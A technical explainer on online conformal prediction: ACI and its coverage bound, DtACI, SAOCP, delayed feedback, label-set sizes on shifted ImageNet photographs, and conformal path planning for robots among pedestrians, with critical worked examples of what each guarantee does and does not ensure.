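α(T+1) = α(1) + γ(αT − number of misses),

which rearranges to

number of misses − αT = (α(1) − α(T+1)) / γ.

Since α(T+1) lies between −γ and 1 + γ, the absolute value of the right-hand side is at most (max{α(1), 1 − α(1)} + γ)/γ. Dividing by T bounds the gap between the observed miss rate and α. With α(1) = 0.1 and γ = 0.005, the bound is (0.9 + 0.005)/(0.005T) = 181/T.

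The bound holds for any data, even data an opponent picks to cause trouble, but it is weak for a long time. For the first 201 days it rules out nothing. After 1,810 days, or about seven years of trading, it allows a gap of 10 percentage points, so the miss rate could be anywhere from 0% to 20%. It guarantees a gap of at most 1 point only after 18,100 days, or about 72 years of trading.

The rearranged equation limits misses more tightly than the bound does. The level starts at 0.1 and can't fall below −0.005, so the number of misses can never exceed 10% of the days by more than 21. In the first year of 250 days, ACI can miss on at most 45 days, or 18%. The figure of 181 comes from the opposite case, in which the intervals are too wide and the level climbs towards 1.

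The limit of 21 applies only when counting from the start. After a long calm, the level may be much higher than 0.1, so it has further to fall. In an extreme case, 400 hits in a row would raise it to 0.3, and a crisis could then produce 67 misses in a row before the interval became unlimited.

### A useless forecaster with a better guarantee

A forecaster could ignore the data, output every possible value for nine days, output the empty set on the tenth, and repeat. Its forecasts would be useless, but its miss count would never differ from 10% of the days by more than 0.9, so its miss rate after T days would be within 0.9/T of 10%. That bound is 200 times tighter than ACI's. The forecaster would also pass the 500-day coverage test, since every 500-day window contains exactly 50 misses.

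Researchers know this objection well. *Improved Online Conformal Prediction via Strongly Adaptive Online Learning* (2023) describes a method that outputs the widest interval for the first 90% of the time and a zero-width interval for the rest. One baseline in *Online Conformal Prediction via Universal Portfolio Algorithms* (2026) alternates infinite and empty sets. *Beyond Conformal Predictors* (2024) points out that the proof of ACI's bound uses no property of conformal prediction. The proof only requires the set to include everything at level 0 and nothing at level 1, and the sets in between can be completely random.

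ACI guarantees coverage only as a long-run average, not for the next case. The ordinary marginal guarantee does apply to the next case, although a useless rule can satisfy it too. The useless forecaster is certain to miss on every tenth day, yet its long-run average is still on target. *Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction* (2026) notes that the long-run average ensures neither reliable coverage at any single time nor informative sets. ACI also needs the true answer after every step, which split conformal prediction does not.

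Osbert Bastani and co-authors argued in 2022 that ACI itself could behave a little like the useless forecaster. Its working level might swing between too high and too low, so that the average comes out right only because errors in both directions cancel. A large step size makes this more likely. At γ = 0.05, three misses in a row take the level from 0.1 to below zero.

Gibbs and Candès have a partial answer from a second theorem. It assumes that the data depend on a hidden state that changes over time, that the score and the calibration scores never change, and that ACI has run long enough to settle. Under these assumptions, the average squared distance between the daily miss probability and α is at most

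L(1+γ)/γ × (average daily change in the ideal working level) + Lγ/2,

where L measures how sharply the miss probability responds to the working level and equals 1 in the ideal case. The first term shrinks as γ grows and the second grows with it, which is the trade-off between fast reaction and stability. With γ = 0.005, L = 1 and no change in the data, the bound allows a typical deviation of 5 percentage points. If the ideal level moves by just 0.0001 a day on average, it allows 15. The theorem doesn't cover the volatility experiment, which refits the model and updates the calibration scores every day.

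The pinball loss also excludes the useless forecaster, because it penalises width as well as misses. At α = 0.1, a miss adds 0.9 to the loss for each unit by which the interval fell short, and a hit adds 0.1 for each unit of unnecessary width. Regret is a method's total loss minus the total loss of the best single width, chosen in hindsight. The useless forecaster's regret grows in proportion to T, so a method whose regret grows more slowly can't be useless in the same way.

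Low regret doesn't guarantee coverage, so a method needs guarantees for both. *Adaptive Conformal Inference by Betting* (2024) provides them with an update that treats each step as a bet and has no step size to choose. Its coverage guarantee requires scores with a fixed upper limit, which the volatility scores lack because a price can always jump further than before. The original ACI doesn't have this requirement, because it outputs an unlimited interval whenever its working level falls below zero.

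### Interval width after a run of misses

Under split conformal prediction, differences in set size come only from the model, whereas under ACI the width depends on the day's forecast, the last 1,250 scores, and how often recent intervals have missed the true value.

The table shows how much the last of these matters. It gives the upper end of the interval for the same forecast at different working levels, with α = 0.1, γ = 0.005, and calibration scores that follow the GARCH model exactly.

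| Working level | Misses so far, compared with 10% of days | Upper end of the interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 10 fewer | 2.1 × forecast |
| 0.10 | equal | 2.7 × forecast |
| 0.05 | 10 more | 3.8 × forecast |
| 0.01 | 18 more | 6.6 × forecast |
| below 0 | more than 20 more | no limit |

An interval 40% wider than last month's may mean that the model forecasts a more volatile day, or that the conformal method has missed ten more times than it should have. *Online Conformal Prediction with Efficiency Guarantees* (2025) similarly notes that a large set may reflect either an uncertain model or an inefficient conformal method.

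An engineer can separate the causes by recording the working level next to the width. The working level is an exact running count of surplus misses, which follows from the rearranged equation in the proof. Because it uses the answers, it can reveal a change in the relation between input and answer that set sizes under a fixed threshold can't.

The working level also moves when nothing is wrong. In the ideal case, where the miss probability equals the working level, a short calculation gives the level a standard deviation of about √(γα(1−α)/2), which is 0.015 with these settings. A level of 0.09 is therefore within the normal range, while a level below 0.055 is more than three standard deviations under the 0.1 target. If the true miss rate jumps from 10% to 30%, the level at first falls by about 0.001 a day, so it takes at least 45 trading days, or nine weeks, to reach 0.055. A larger step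 size shortens the wait but also increases the normal fluctuations.

The choice of score affects how much the working level has to change. When Gibbs and Candès stopped dividing the score by the forecast, ACI's coverage swung much further from 90%. Undivided scores rise and fall with market volatility, so the ideal working level keeps moving and ACI has to keep adjusting. A larger step size only partly reduced the problem.

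### Several step sizes at once

The best step size depends on how fast the data change, which is unknown in advance and may vary over time. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (Gibbs and Candès, 2023) addresses this problem with dynamically-tuned ACI (DtACI).

1. Run several copies of ACI side by side, each with its own step size and working level.
2. After each answer, find the highest working level at which the set would still have contained it.
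3. Charge each copy a pinball loss for the distance between its own level and that one. Too high a level, which causes a miss, costs nine times as much per unit as too low a level when α = 0.1.
4. Multiply each copy's weight by a factor that shrinks as its loss grows, then give every copy a small equal share of the total weight.
5. Pick the next working level from one of the copies at random, with probabilities proportional to the weights.

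ACI's update fits the same framework, since it is one gradient descent step on this pinball loss. The slope is −α after a hit and 1 − α after a miss, and subtracting γ times the slope gives the ACI rule.

The small equal share in the fourth step matters when a crisis follows years of calm. During the calm, the copy with a small step size gains most of the weight. Without the share, the weight of the copy with a large step size would shrink so much that it would take a long time to recover. AgACI, an earlier method by Margaux Zaffran and co-authors, weights old and recent losses similarly, so it can settle on a good step size when data change at a constant rate but can react slowly to an abrupt shift.

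Gibbs and Candès prove that DtACI's regret is small over every time interval of a chosen length, and they bound its coverage error over such an interval by how fast the ideal working level changes within it. These local guarantees are closer to what a user wants than an average over the whole history. They tested DtACI on stock volatility and COVID-19 case counts, and report evidence that its coverage didn't come from swings above and below the target that cancel out. DtACI adds two settings, the strength of the reweighting and the size of the equal share, and they propose fixed values for both that worked across many environments.

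Conformal PID control, which Anastasios Angelopoulos, Emmanuel Candès and Ryan Tibshirani published in 2023, is named after the proportional–integral–derivative controllers that keep ovens and engines at a set point. It adjusts the score threshold directly, using the latest hit or miss, the accumulated surplus of misses, and a forecast of the scores. The forecast is the main difference from ACI, which widens its intervals only after it has begun to miss. Conformal PID control can widen them beforehand if the coming change is predictable. Like ACI, it guarantees long-run coverage.

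### What a tight long-run guarantee costs

ACI with a constant step size never settles, even if the data are perfectly stable, because each hit or miss moves the level. Decaying step sizes remedy this by making the threshold move a lot at first and then less and less.

For scores between 0 and B, Gui, Barber and Ma (2026) state in *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage* that a step size of c/t^(1−β) at step t, with β between 0 and 1, keeps the gap after T steps to at most (B+c)/c × T^(−β), whatever the data. Angelopoulos, Barber and Stephen Bates had already shown that if β is below 1/2 and the data are independent draws from one source, the threshold also converges to the right value under mild conditions, so coverage at each step converges to 90%.

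With B = c = 1 and β = 0.4, the gap after 10,000 steps is at most 5 percentage points, and the step size has shrunk from 1 to 0.004. A miss now raises the threshold by only 0.0036 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is good on a stable stream but too slow if a crisis arrives. Decaying steps therefore suit streams that are probably stable, unlike volatility in 2008.

Gui and colleagues ask whether any method can have both a tight long-run guarantee and steady coverage on stable data. This is difficult because even a perfect forecaster doesn't satisfy a tight guarantee. If it misses each day with a probability of exactly 10%, independently of other days, its miss count after T days typically differs from 10% of T by about 0.3√T. After 4,900 days, that is 21 misses, so about one perfect forecaster in six would have more surplus misses than ACI can ever have with the settings above. To meet its guarantee,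 ACI must widen its intervals after unlucky runs of misses and narrow them after lucky runs of hits, although nothing in the data has changed, which adds noise for anyone who uses the width as a warning.

They then determine exactly how much a long-run guarantee increases disagreement with the ideal set. A disagreement is a day on which either the method's set or the ideal set contains the true answer, but not both. Suppose a method must keep the gap within a constant times T^(−β). Even without a long-run guarantee, every method disagrees on roughly √T days in the worst case, because it has to learn the right threshold from data. For β up to 1/2, the guarantee does not raise this rate. Above 1/2, the number of disagreements must grow at least like T^β. ACI with a constant step size has β = 1, the tightest guarantee and the one that forces the most disagreements. With decaying steps, its disagreements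 grow like T^((1+β)/2), faster than necessary for every β between 0 and 1.

The paper's own method reaches the best possible rate with a simple rule. It outputs the ordinary split conformal set, recalibrated on all past scores, unless a miss would break the promised limit, in which case it outputs every possible value. If a hit would break the limit on the other side, it outputs the empty set. In simulations with 250,000 steps and 500 repetitions, the rule had almost no downside at β = 0.3, and ACI built up disagreements faster at every β compared.

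These results are for stable data, and the same rule looks much worse in a crisis. With a limit of 0.5√t, the method is allowed about 17 surplus misses by day 1,250. If the interval from past scores then misses every day, the method soon uses these up. After that, it has to output every possible value for about nine days before it can use the outdated interval for one more day, which misses, so it follows the same routine as the useless forecaster. Gui and colleagues list keeping sets informative under drift as an open question. They also describe recent methods that detect a drift and then recalibrate. These methods come close to the best possible rates for coverage at each step on independent data with change points, but they have no long-run guarantee for arbitrary data.

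### Recomputing the old scores

ACI and most of its successors adjust the error level but not the calibration scores. After a shift, those scores are out of date because they come from old data and an old model. *Online Conformal Inference with Retrospective Adjustment for Faster Adaptation to Distribution Shift* (Jun and Ohn, 2026) fixes the second problem by updating the model whenever a new answer arrives and recomputing every score in the window with the updated model.

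Each score should still come from a model that hasn't seen the case in question. Doing this directly requires refitting the model once for every case in the window, at every step. Some regression methods allow a shortcut. The error on case i of a model fitted without case i equals the full model's error on that case divided by 1 − S, where S is the weight that the full model's prediction for case i gives to that case's own answer. If the full model misses by 2 and S is 0.2, the error without case i is 2.5. For a window of n cases, this shortcut and a fast way of updating the model reduce the work per step from order n⁴ to order n². For the study's window of 250 cases, n² is 62,500 and n⁴ is 3.9 billion.

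They compared this with ACI on the same regression method without recomputation, in 1,000-step simulations where the relation between inputs and answers changed abruptly at step 251. The target coverage was 90%.

| Simulation | Coverage, old scores kept | Mean width | Coverage, scores recomputed | Mean width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear relation | 95.5% | 4.13 | 90.5% | 2.89 |
| Curved relation | 93.7% | 2.63 | 90.3% | 2.13 |

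The intervals were 30% and 19% narrower, with coverage closer to the target. The version that kept its old scores overcovered because the large errors from just after the change stayed in its window after the model had learned the new relation. ACI should correct for this by raising the working level, but it does so slowly, and its bound allows a long period of overcoverage.

Jun and Ohn also forecast the share price of the insurer AIG from its previous ten values, using 3,000 observations on either side of 15 September 2008. The methods that kept their old scores lost coverage sharply at the break, widened their intervals and recovered gradually. With recomputed scores, coverage stayed nearly constant and the intervals hardly widened. This is clearly better for forecasting, but it removes part of the signal for someone who relies on sudden widening to notice a crisis.

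The method works only for models with the shortcut, which excludes ordinary neural networks, and the choice of window strongly affects the results. The text also defines the two extremes the wrong way round, making the set empty when the working level is below 0 and unlimited when it is above 1. Implementing this rule as written would break the guarantee, because an empty set always misses and each miss lowers the level further.

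### Answers that arrive late or never

A forecast of volatility 20 trading days ahead can't be checked until those 20 days have passed. Gibbs and Candès identified this kind of delay as an open problem in 2021, and several papers from 2026 address it.

El Halabi and Brandt (2026), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback*, study the direct extension, which sets the level for day t + τ by correcting the level for day t with the outcome of day t. With a delay of τ = 5, the level for day 6 depends on day 1, and the level for day 11 depends on day 6. The stream thus splits into five ACI sequences, each covering every fifth day. The old proof applies to each sequence, and adding the bounds gives a total bound τ times as large. With the settings above and a delay of 20 days, the gap is at most 3,620/T.

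The method really does adapt slowly, as the bound suggests, because each of the 20 sequences learns only from its own days. It takes 23 misses in each sequence, or 460 days of uninterrupted misses, before all the intervals become unlimited, compared with 23 days without the delay. *Online Conformal Prediction for Non-Exchangeable Panel Data* (2026), which deals with many series observed together, has a variant whose long-run result depends much less on the delay. It keeps one working level, and the surplus of misses among the answers received so far again equals the change in the level divided by γ. A delay of up to D steps lets the level overshoot to at most 1 + Dγα. With α = 0.1, γ = 0.005 and D = 20, that is 1.01 instead of 1.0005, so the largest possible shortfall of misses rises only from 180 to 182. The limit on excess misses needs further assumptions and holds only with high probability.

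How much a delay hurts also depends on how long past data stay informative. El Halabi and Brandt divide the delay by the data's memory, the time it takes for the dependence between two observations to fall to 37% of its starting value. In a GARCH model, the memory depends on the sum of the two weights on the previous day's figures. If the sum is 0.99, the memory is about 100 days, and a 20-day delay is only a fifth of that. If the sum is 0.9, the memory is 9.5 days, and the same delay is about twice as long as the memory.

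In their simulations, this ratio summarised overall performance well when the forecast errors were correlated over time. It did so less well with GARCH data, but there it showed more clearly when dividing the score by the current volatility helps and when it does harm. The division was essential for one-day forecasts, but if the delay is long compared with the memory, today's volatility is a poor guide to volatility on the day being forecast, and scaling the interval by it can make the interval worse.

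Sometimes an answer is available only if someone pays for it. In *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (2026), the method receives an answer only when it requests one, and its expected regret over T steps grows at most like T^(2/3). Handling delays of up to n steps again requires running n copies in turn. Each copy handles T/n steps, so the total bound grows by a factor of n^(1/3). For example, a delay of eight steps doubles the bound.

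Missing outcomes are harder to handle when they are not missing at random. If an exchange suspends trading in a share on its worst days, there is no return to check on the days when the interval would most likely have missed. An ACI update that skips those days counts hits and misses only on the others. The working level can then stay near 0.1, with a long-run miss rate of 10% on the recorded days, even though the method fails on the days that mattered most.

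## A stream of photographs that grows worse over time

An online method such as ACI responds to misses by enlarging its prediction sets. This means a wider interval for a share price and more labels for a classifier, possibly hundreds if there are 1,000 classes. Kasa and colleagues measured this effect on a stream of ImageNet-C photographs whose artificial damage varies between mild and severe. With a 90% target and a threshold fixed in advance on ordinary photographs, the sets held about 3 labels and contained the right one only 59% of the time. DtACI brought coverage back to 90%, with sets of 101 labels on average.

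### Why one step size is not enough

The simplest online method for a classifier applies ACI's update directly to the score threshold. At α = 0.1, a miss raises the threshold by 0.9γ and a hit lowers it by 0.1γ.

Suppose mild damage needs a threshold of 0.9, severe damage needs 1.5, and the stream switches between them every 500 images. With γ = 0.01, each miss raises the threshold by 0.009, so it takes at least 67 images to rise from 0.9 to 1.5. When the damage becomes mild again, each hit lowers the threshold by only 0.001. Returning to 0.9 would take about 600 images, longer than the mild stretch lasts, so the sets stay too large throughout it. With γ = 0.1, the threshold reaches 1.5 after 7 misses and returns after about 60 hits, but every chance miss in a steady stretch adds 0.09, so the sets change size even though the level of damage hasn't changed.

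DtACI makes it easier to choose a step size by running several at once. Each copy still runs over the whole stream, and regret, the usual measure of success, is also computed over the whole stream. Suppose the smallest threshold that covers the truth is 1 for the first 500 steps and 100 for the next 500. The best single threshold in hindsight is 100, because lowering it by one unit would reduce the loss by 0.1 per step in the first half but increase it by 0.9 per step in the second. A method that used 100 throughout would have zero regret, even though its sets would be far too large in the first half.

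Aadyot Bhatnagar and co-authors use a similar example in *Improved Online Conformal Prediction via Strongly Adaptive Online Learning* to motivate a stricter measure, strongly adaptive regret, which is the largest regret over any stretch of a given length. Over the first 500 steps, the best threshold is 1, so the method that used 100 has a regret of 500 × 0.1 × 99 = 4,950.

### Experts with different lifetimes

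Strongly adaptive online conformal prediction (SAOCP) combines many small online methods, called experts, that start at different times and run for different periods.

1. At every step t, start a new expert with the current combined threshold and a weight of zero.
2. Give it a lifetime of 32 times the largest power of two that divides t. (The factor 32 is the setting for images.)
3. After each true label, let every active expert move its own threshold, in steps that shrink roughly with the square root of its age.
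4. Raise an expert's weight when its pinball loss is lower than that of the combined threshold, and reduce it when the loss is higher.
5. Average the experts' thresholds, using these weights and a factor that favours earlier starts, to get the next threshold.

The expert that starts at image 96 is active for 32 × 32 = 1,024 images, while the one that starts at image 97 is active for only 32. After 1,000 images, 111 experts are active. When the damage suddenly becomes severe, the old experts adjust too slowly. The young ones take larger steps, soon do better than the combination, and gain weight in it. When the damage is steady, the long-lived experts do better and the threshold settles.

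Bhatnagar and colleagues prove that, over any stretch of k images in a stream of T, the regret is at most 15D√(k(log T + 1)), where D is the largest threshold an image can need. The bound holds for all lengths k at once, whereas DtACI reaches the same rate only for one length chosen in advance. The constant makes the bound weak in practice, because a single image can add only about 0.9D to the loss. With T = 10,000, the bound exceeds the largest possible loss on any stretch shorter than about 2,800 images.

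The coverage guarantee is weaker than ACI's. It applies to a variant that picks one expert at random instead of averaging, and it depends on how smoothly the weights change. With only one expert, the bound on the gap between the miss rate and α shrinks roughly like T^(−1/4). Halving that bound takes about 16 times as many images, compared with twice as many for ACI.

The experiments are more encouraging. On 4,227 daily time series with a forecaster based on decision trees, split conformal prediction covered 77% of values at a 90% target, DtACI covered 85% and SAOCP covered 87%. In the worst stretch of 20 steps, their coverage was off target by 47, 31 and 21 percentage points. SAOCP also had the narrowest intervals. On daily banking data with little shift, all the methods did about equally well.

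Bhatnagar and colleagues drew 500 photographs at each level of damage. They either switched suddenly between undamaged and the most severely damaged photographs or went through all the levels in turn. SAOCP and a single expert run alone stayed closest to 90% coverage, and the difference was clearest just after a sudden change. All the adaptive methods produced sets of similar size.

### What 90% coverage cost in labels

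Kasa and colleagues slightly modified this design so that damage rises from level 1 to level 5 and back. They ran SAOCP, DtACI (under its earlier name, FACI) and three methods from Zhang, Bombara and Yang (2024), *Discounted Adaptive Online Learning*. MagL computes its threshold from the running surplus of misses, and the threshold grows faster than exponentially with that surplus. MagL-D gives old misses less and less weight, and MagDis is a simplified version.

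The methods in the last three rows need no labels during use. ETA is an existing technique for updating the network, and Kasa and colleagues proposed ECP and EACP. The last two columns give coverage and set size over the worst run of 128 consecutive images, chosen separately for each measure.

| Method | Coverage | Mean set size | Largest coverage error, in points | Largest mean set size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
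| Fixed threshold | 59% | 3.1 | 70 | 3.6 |
| SAOCP | 79% | 145 | 24 | 353 |
| DtACI | 90% | 101 | 7 | 455 |
| MagL | 90% | 117 | 6 | 573 |
| MagL-D | 90% | 403 | 5 | 856 |
| MagDis | 90% | 417 | 6 | 841 |
| ETA | 69% | 2.9 | 52 | 3.4 |
| ECP | 84% | 36.6 | 35 | 90.4 |
| EACP | 88% | 22.4 | 20 | 47.8 |

When the damage jumped between levels 1 and 5, the pattern was similar. DtACI covered 90% with 142 labels, and EACP 86% with 23.

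Sets this large can carry almost no information. A set of 856 labels picked at random from 1,000 would contain the correct one 86% of the time. The averages also don't show how set size varies between images. A method that gave one image in ten all 1,000 labels and the rest a single label would average 101 labels, the same as DtACI, but an operator would see only singletons and useless sets.

The ranking depends heavily on the set-up. In Zhang, Bombara and Yang's own test, which also followed Bhatnagar and colleagues' design, every method's sets averaged between 118 and 130 labels. SAOCP and MagL-D both covered 88%, and MagL-D used 119 labels, a third of the 355 it used on Kasa and colleagues' sudden shift. Each group was testing its own method against others. Zhiyu Zhang and Heng Yang co-wrote both papers, so at least the large MagL sets don't come from a rival's careless implementation.

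In Zhang, Bombara and Yang's test, split conformal prediction recalibrated on all past scores had the largest sets (130 labels) and the lowest coverage (84%). In its worst run of 100 images, it covered only 43%. A plausible reason is that a threshold based on the whole past is too high for mild images, which adds unnecessary labels, and too low for severe ones.

A small coverage error in the worst window is not always good. Even a perfect forecaster's misses cluster by chance, so over a few thousand images, coverage would usually be about 8 points off in some window of 128. MagL-D's worst window is only 5 points off, which suggests that it makes up for misses with oversized sets. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024) warn against the same misreading in *Online conformal prediction with decaying step sizes*. On ImageNet photographs without any shift, a fixed step size gave steadier coverage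 over moving windows than a shrinking one, but the probability that each set contained the correct label was much less stable.

### Enlarging the sets without labels

All the online methods in the table receive the correct label after every image, which few deployed classifiers do. ECP (entropy scaled conformal prediction) uses the entropy of the network's probabilities, −Σ p log p, instead of these labels. The entropy is 0 when one label has all the probability, 2.3 when ten labels share it equally, and 6.9 when all 1,000 do.

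The method adjusts THR's minimum probability using a group of unlabelled test images. It computes the entropy of the model's predicted probabilities for each image and, for a 90% target, takes the 90th percentile, u. It then divides the minimum probability by u, or by u² in the version shown in the table, but never by less than 1. If the minimum is 0.15, a set can hold at most 6 labels. With u equal to 3, the first version lowers the minimum to 0.05, which allows up to 20 labels, and the second lowers it to about 0.017, which allows up to 60.

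EACP also uses ETA to update the network during use. On each batch of 64 images, ETA discards outputs similar to earlier ones, gives more weight to low-entropy images, and makes one small change to the network that lowers the entropy. ECP then scales the updated network's probabilities. The update tends to make the sets smaller, and it often improves coverage because the network gets better at the damaged images.

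Neither method has a coverage guarantee. Kasa and colleagues also chose between u and u² by using the true labels to compute the ideal correction on several shifted datasets. These included datasets they report results for, so the results may be better than they would be on a new kind of shift.

They also tested fixed shifts, where the conditions change once and stay changed. The table gives coverage (the target is 90%) and mean set size for the u² versions.

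| Test images | Fixed threshold | ECP | EACP |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 | 81%, 2.5 | 91%, 7.6 | 91%, 8.7 |
| ImageNet-R | 50%, 3.4 | 72%, 23.3 | 80%, 16.1 |
| ImageNet-A | 3%, 3.4 | 27%, 15.1 | 30%, 10.1 |
| Wild animals, new camera sites | 84%, 3.9 | 88%, 5.5 | 89%, 5.6 |
| Cells, new laboratory batches | 84%, 81.8 | 90%, 137 | 93%, 177 |
| Satellite images, later years | 87%, 6.2 | 96%, 15.3 | 94%, 16.4 |

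The methods work well on moderate shifts. On the satellite images they overshoot, and their sets contain more than twice as many labels as those from the fixed threshold. This can happen because ECP doesn't compare u with its value on the calibration photographs. If u is already above 1 on those photographs, the sets grow even when nothing has changed.

ImageNet-A is the clearest failure, partly because the table uses a ResNet-50, the kind of network its makers chose the photographs to fool. With ViT-B, a better network, EACP covered 76% with 6.4 labels, still well short of 90%. (Kasa and colleagues give the ResNet-50's EACP set size as 10.1 in one place and 19.1 in another.)

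At the highest level of Gaussian noise, the fixed threshold covered 7% of images, ECP covered 38%, and EACP, which also updates the network, covered 84%. Most of the gain came from updating the network. Scaling alone is limited because entropy can't exceed 6.9 with 1,000 classes, so even the u² version lowers the minimum probability by a factor of at most 48. If the network gives the true label a probability below this lowered minimum, the set will exclude it, however high the measured uncertainty.

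Updating can also make matters worse, because lowering entropy makes the network more confident whether or not it is right. On ImageNet-A, ECP without updates had 58% coverage with sets of 204 labels. Adding updates from Tent, a simpler technique, cut the sets to 24 labels and coverage to 40%.

*Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift* (Siahkali, Verma and Gupta, 2026) gives a lower bound on coverage for a related method, which recalibrates on unlabelled images by treating the classifier's guesses as labels. The top guess always has the best score, so using it every time would set the threshold too low. The method therefore mixes in randomly drawn labels according to the classifier's uncertainty. The bound requires that the images of each class have shifted by a limited amount, which is hard to check without labels. In tests on small images,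 the method reduced the loss of coverage, again with larger sets.

### What an operator learns from a hundred labels

An operator who sees a set of 100 labels can tell that the system is in trouble, but not what is in the photograph. Someone picking a label from the set at random would be right less than 1% of the time. Sets of about 30 labels helped people label distorted photographs, but sets of about 91 did not, so EACP's average of 22 could still help someone who knows the classes.

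The fixed threshold fails in a more dangerous way, because its sets look informative. Its coverage fell to 20% in the worst window, yet the mean set size never exceeded 3.6 labels in any window, barely above the overall average of 3.1. ETA alone has the same fault. It raised coverage by 10 points while making the sets slightly smaller, but covered only 38% in its worst window. Kasa and colleagues regard this near-constant size as undesirable, since greater uncertainty should produce larger sets.

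Online methods produce large sets when the images get worse, but they rely on the true labels to adjust. An operator who has those labels could instead plot how often the classifier's top guess is wrong. That plot would show the problem at least as soon as the set sizes do, and it would return to normal faster once the images improve, because the threshold comes down slowly. The benefit of an online method is its coverage, which matters if someone will use the contents of the sets.

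EACP's set size is more useful as an alarm because it is available before the correct label is known. The mean set size reached 48 labels in the largest window, more than twice the average, and across types of image damage, larger sets went with lower coverage. But coverage fell to 70% in the worst window, so a person who relied on the sets' contents would be misled most often when the images were hardest. An operator who only wants an alarm may not need prediction sets, since some methods detect a change directly from unlabelled inputs.

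One practical rule would be to treat any set of more than, say, ten labels as "no answer" and pass the image to a person. As with singletons, the rule's safety depends on how often the accepted sets leave out the true label, which Kasa and colleagues' averages don't show.

Passing images to a person also produces labels, but only for those images. *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* describes a method that receives the correct label only when it requests one. The method is designed to control both coverage and how often it requests labels, while keeping the sets small. If the new conditions last, a batch of labels may be enough to recalibrate. Zhou and colleagues' audited recalibration also reached 90% coverage on a mixture of ordinary and damaged CIFAR-10 photographs.

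## A robot planning its path among pedestrians

A robot on a pavement has to decide whether to move within a fraction of a second, which leaves no time to refer uncertain cases to a person, so a planning program uses the prediction sets directly. A forecasting model estimates where each pedestrian will be over the next few seconds. Conformal prediction puts a circle around each forecast position, and the planner looks for a path that stays out of all the circles. Larger circles make the robot slow down, take a detour or stop.

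### A radius for every forecast

*Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction* (Lindemann, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2022) introduced the basic method. The method requires recorded pedestrian trajectories, some to train the forecaster and the rest for calibration.

1. Run the forecaster on each calibration recording and measure how far each forecast position is from the actual one. If there are several pedestrians, keep the largest distance.
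2. For each number of steps ahead, sort these distances and read off a radius, as in split conformal prediction.
3. In use, search for the cheapest path that keeps a chosen safety distance plus the radius away from every forecast position.
4. Carry out only the first move, observe where everyone went, then forecast and plan again.

Engineers call the last two steps model predictive control. If the safety distance is 0.5 metres and the prediction circle's radius is 0.3 metres, the robot plans to stay at least 0.8 metres from the forecast position. A pedestrian who ends up inside the circle is at least 0.5 metres from the robot.

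The radius grows with the number of steps ahead because forecasts get worse. Like the plain temperature interval, the radius at a given step is the same for every case, so it gives no warning about a particular pedestrian.

### Sharing the error rate among the steps

A run fails if the robot collides at any step, so the circles must hold at all steps together. Lindemann and colleagues therefore divide α by the number of steps. With α = 0.05 and 10 steps, each circle may miss with probability at most 0.5%, so the chance that at least one misses is at most the sum, 5%.

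This makes the circles larger. If forecast errors followed a bell curve in both directions, going from 95% to 99.5% would widen the radius by a third. It also takes more data, because a finite radius at 99.5% needs at least 199 calibration recordings. For 60 steps the minimum is 1,199, and with exactly that many, the radius is the largest error among them.

The sum is a worst case, which occurs when the misses never coincide. In practice, misses often coincide because a pedestrian who turns unexpectedly is likely to be outside several circles in a row. Lindemann and colleagues tested this with three simulated pedestrians, 2,000 calibration recordings, 20 steps and α = 0.05. The pedestrians stayed inside all their circles in 498 of 500 test recordings, or 99.6%, above the 95% target.

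Scoring each recording by its worst step, as KnowNo does with its plans, avoids dividing α among the steps. Each error is first divided by a typical error for that number of steps ahead, because otherwise the longest forecasts would determine every radius and the circle for the next step would be much too large.

Replanning also helps. A robot that follows its first plan to the end relies on forecasts for the whole run, whereas the guarantee for a robot that replans requires only the circle for the next step to hold each time. The circles for later steps keep the robot from moving into a position with no way out. In the test with three pedestrians, replanning lowered the average path cost from 414 to 367.

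The second test put a self-driving car at a simulated crossing with four pedestrians for 30 seconds. The car came closer than the safety distance in 1 of 100 runs, against a limit of 5%. This is weak evidence for the theorem, because the method departed from it in three ways:

- The car planned 60 times per run, but the researchers divided α by only 30 because they had few recordings. The sum then allows a 10% chance of a miss over the full run.
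- For each number of steps ahead, they used the smallest of the radii computed at different times.
- They let the planner enter a circle at a cost, because it could not always find a path that avoided them all.

### A long-run average and a single encounter

The recordings go out of date when people start to walk differently. *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Motion Planning among Dynamic Agents* (Dixit, Lindemann and colleagues, 2022) replaces them with errors observed during the run. At each step, the robot compares a pedestrian's position with the forecasts it made one step ago, two steps ago and so on. It then applies the ACI update separately for each number of steps ahead. The circles grow after a run of bad forecasts, so their radius responds to what the people nearby are doing.

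The guarantee is weaker, however. Over a long run, the next-step circles hold 95% of the time on average, provided the planner always finds a path. A robot that plans ten times a second makes 36,000 plans in an hour, so 1,800 misses are within its target. These could all fall in the same three minutes, when the robot crosses a crowded square, while every circle holds in the empty streets before and after. The average would still be on target, even though the circles had protected nobody in the square. Lindemann and colleagues' theorem, by contrast, limits the probability of any miss during a run, though only for pedestrians like those in the recordings.

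In *When Environments Shift*, Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) try to keep a guarantee for the whole run even when conditions change. They assume that the robot can measure what has changed, such as traffic density. A generative model, trained on data from several conditions, produces artificial forecast errors for the condition the robot observes. The method calibrates on these errors and enlarges the radius to allow for the difference between artificial and real errors.

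The simulations placed a vehicle and two moving obstacles in ten environments, five of which the generative model had not seen. Vehicles that followed their first plan to the end often collided when the radius came from one fixed set of recordings. Some collisions still occurred when the radius came from artificial errors without the enlargement. With the enlargement, coverage stayed at or above the 90% target and the vehicle was almost always safe. The enlargement has to be sized using real data from the new condition or similar ones. The calculation took less than half a second per plan, which may still be too slow for a simulation that moves every eighth of a second.

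### When no path is left

All these guarantees assume that the planner finds a path outside the circles at every step. If the circles are large or the pavement is crowded, there may be no such path, and the guarantees no longer apply. This is most likely when forecasts are poor and people are close.

Dixit and colleagues' own test illustrates the problem. A simulated drone had to dodge a flying frisbee in 1,000 runs at each of two error rates. With their method, the drone passed closer to the frisbee than with two competing methods, which they count as an advantage because it avoids needless detours. At α = 0.025, their planner always found a path in only 83.8% of runs, and the drone dodged the frisbee in 99.2% of those. A method that assumes forecast errors are bell-shaped found a path in 97.1% of runs and dodged the frisbee in all of them. If runs without a path count as failures, the success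 rates are 83% for Dixit and colleagues' method and 97% for the other.

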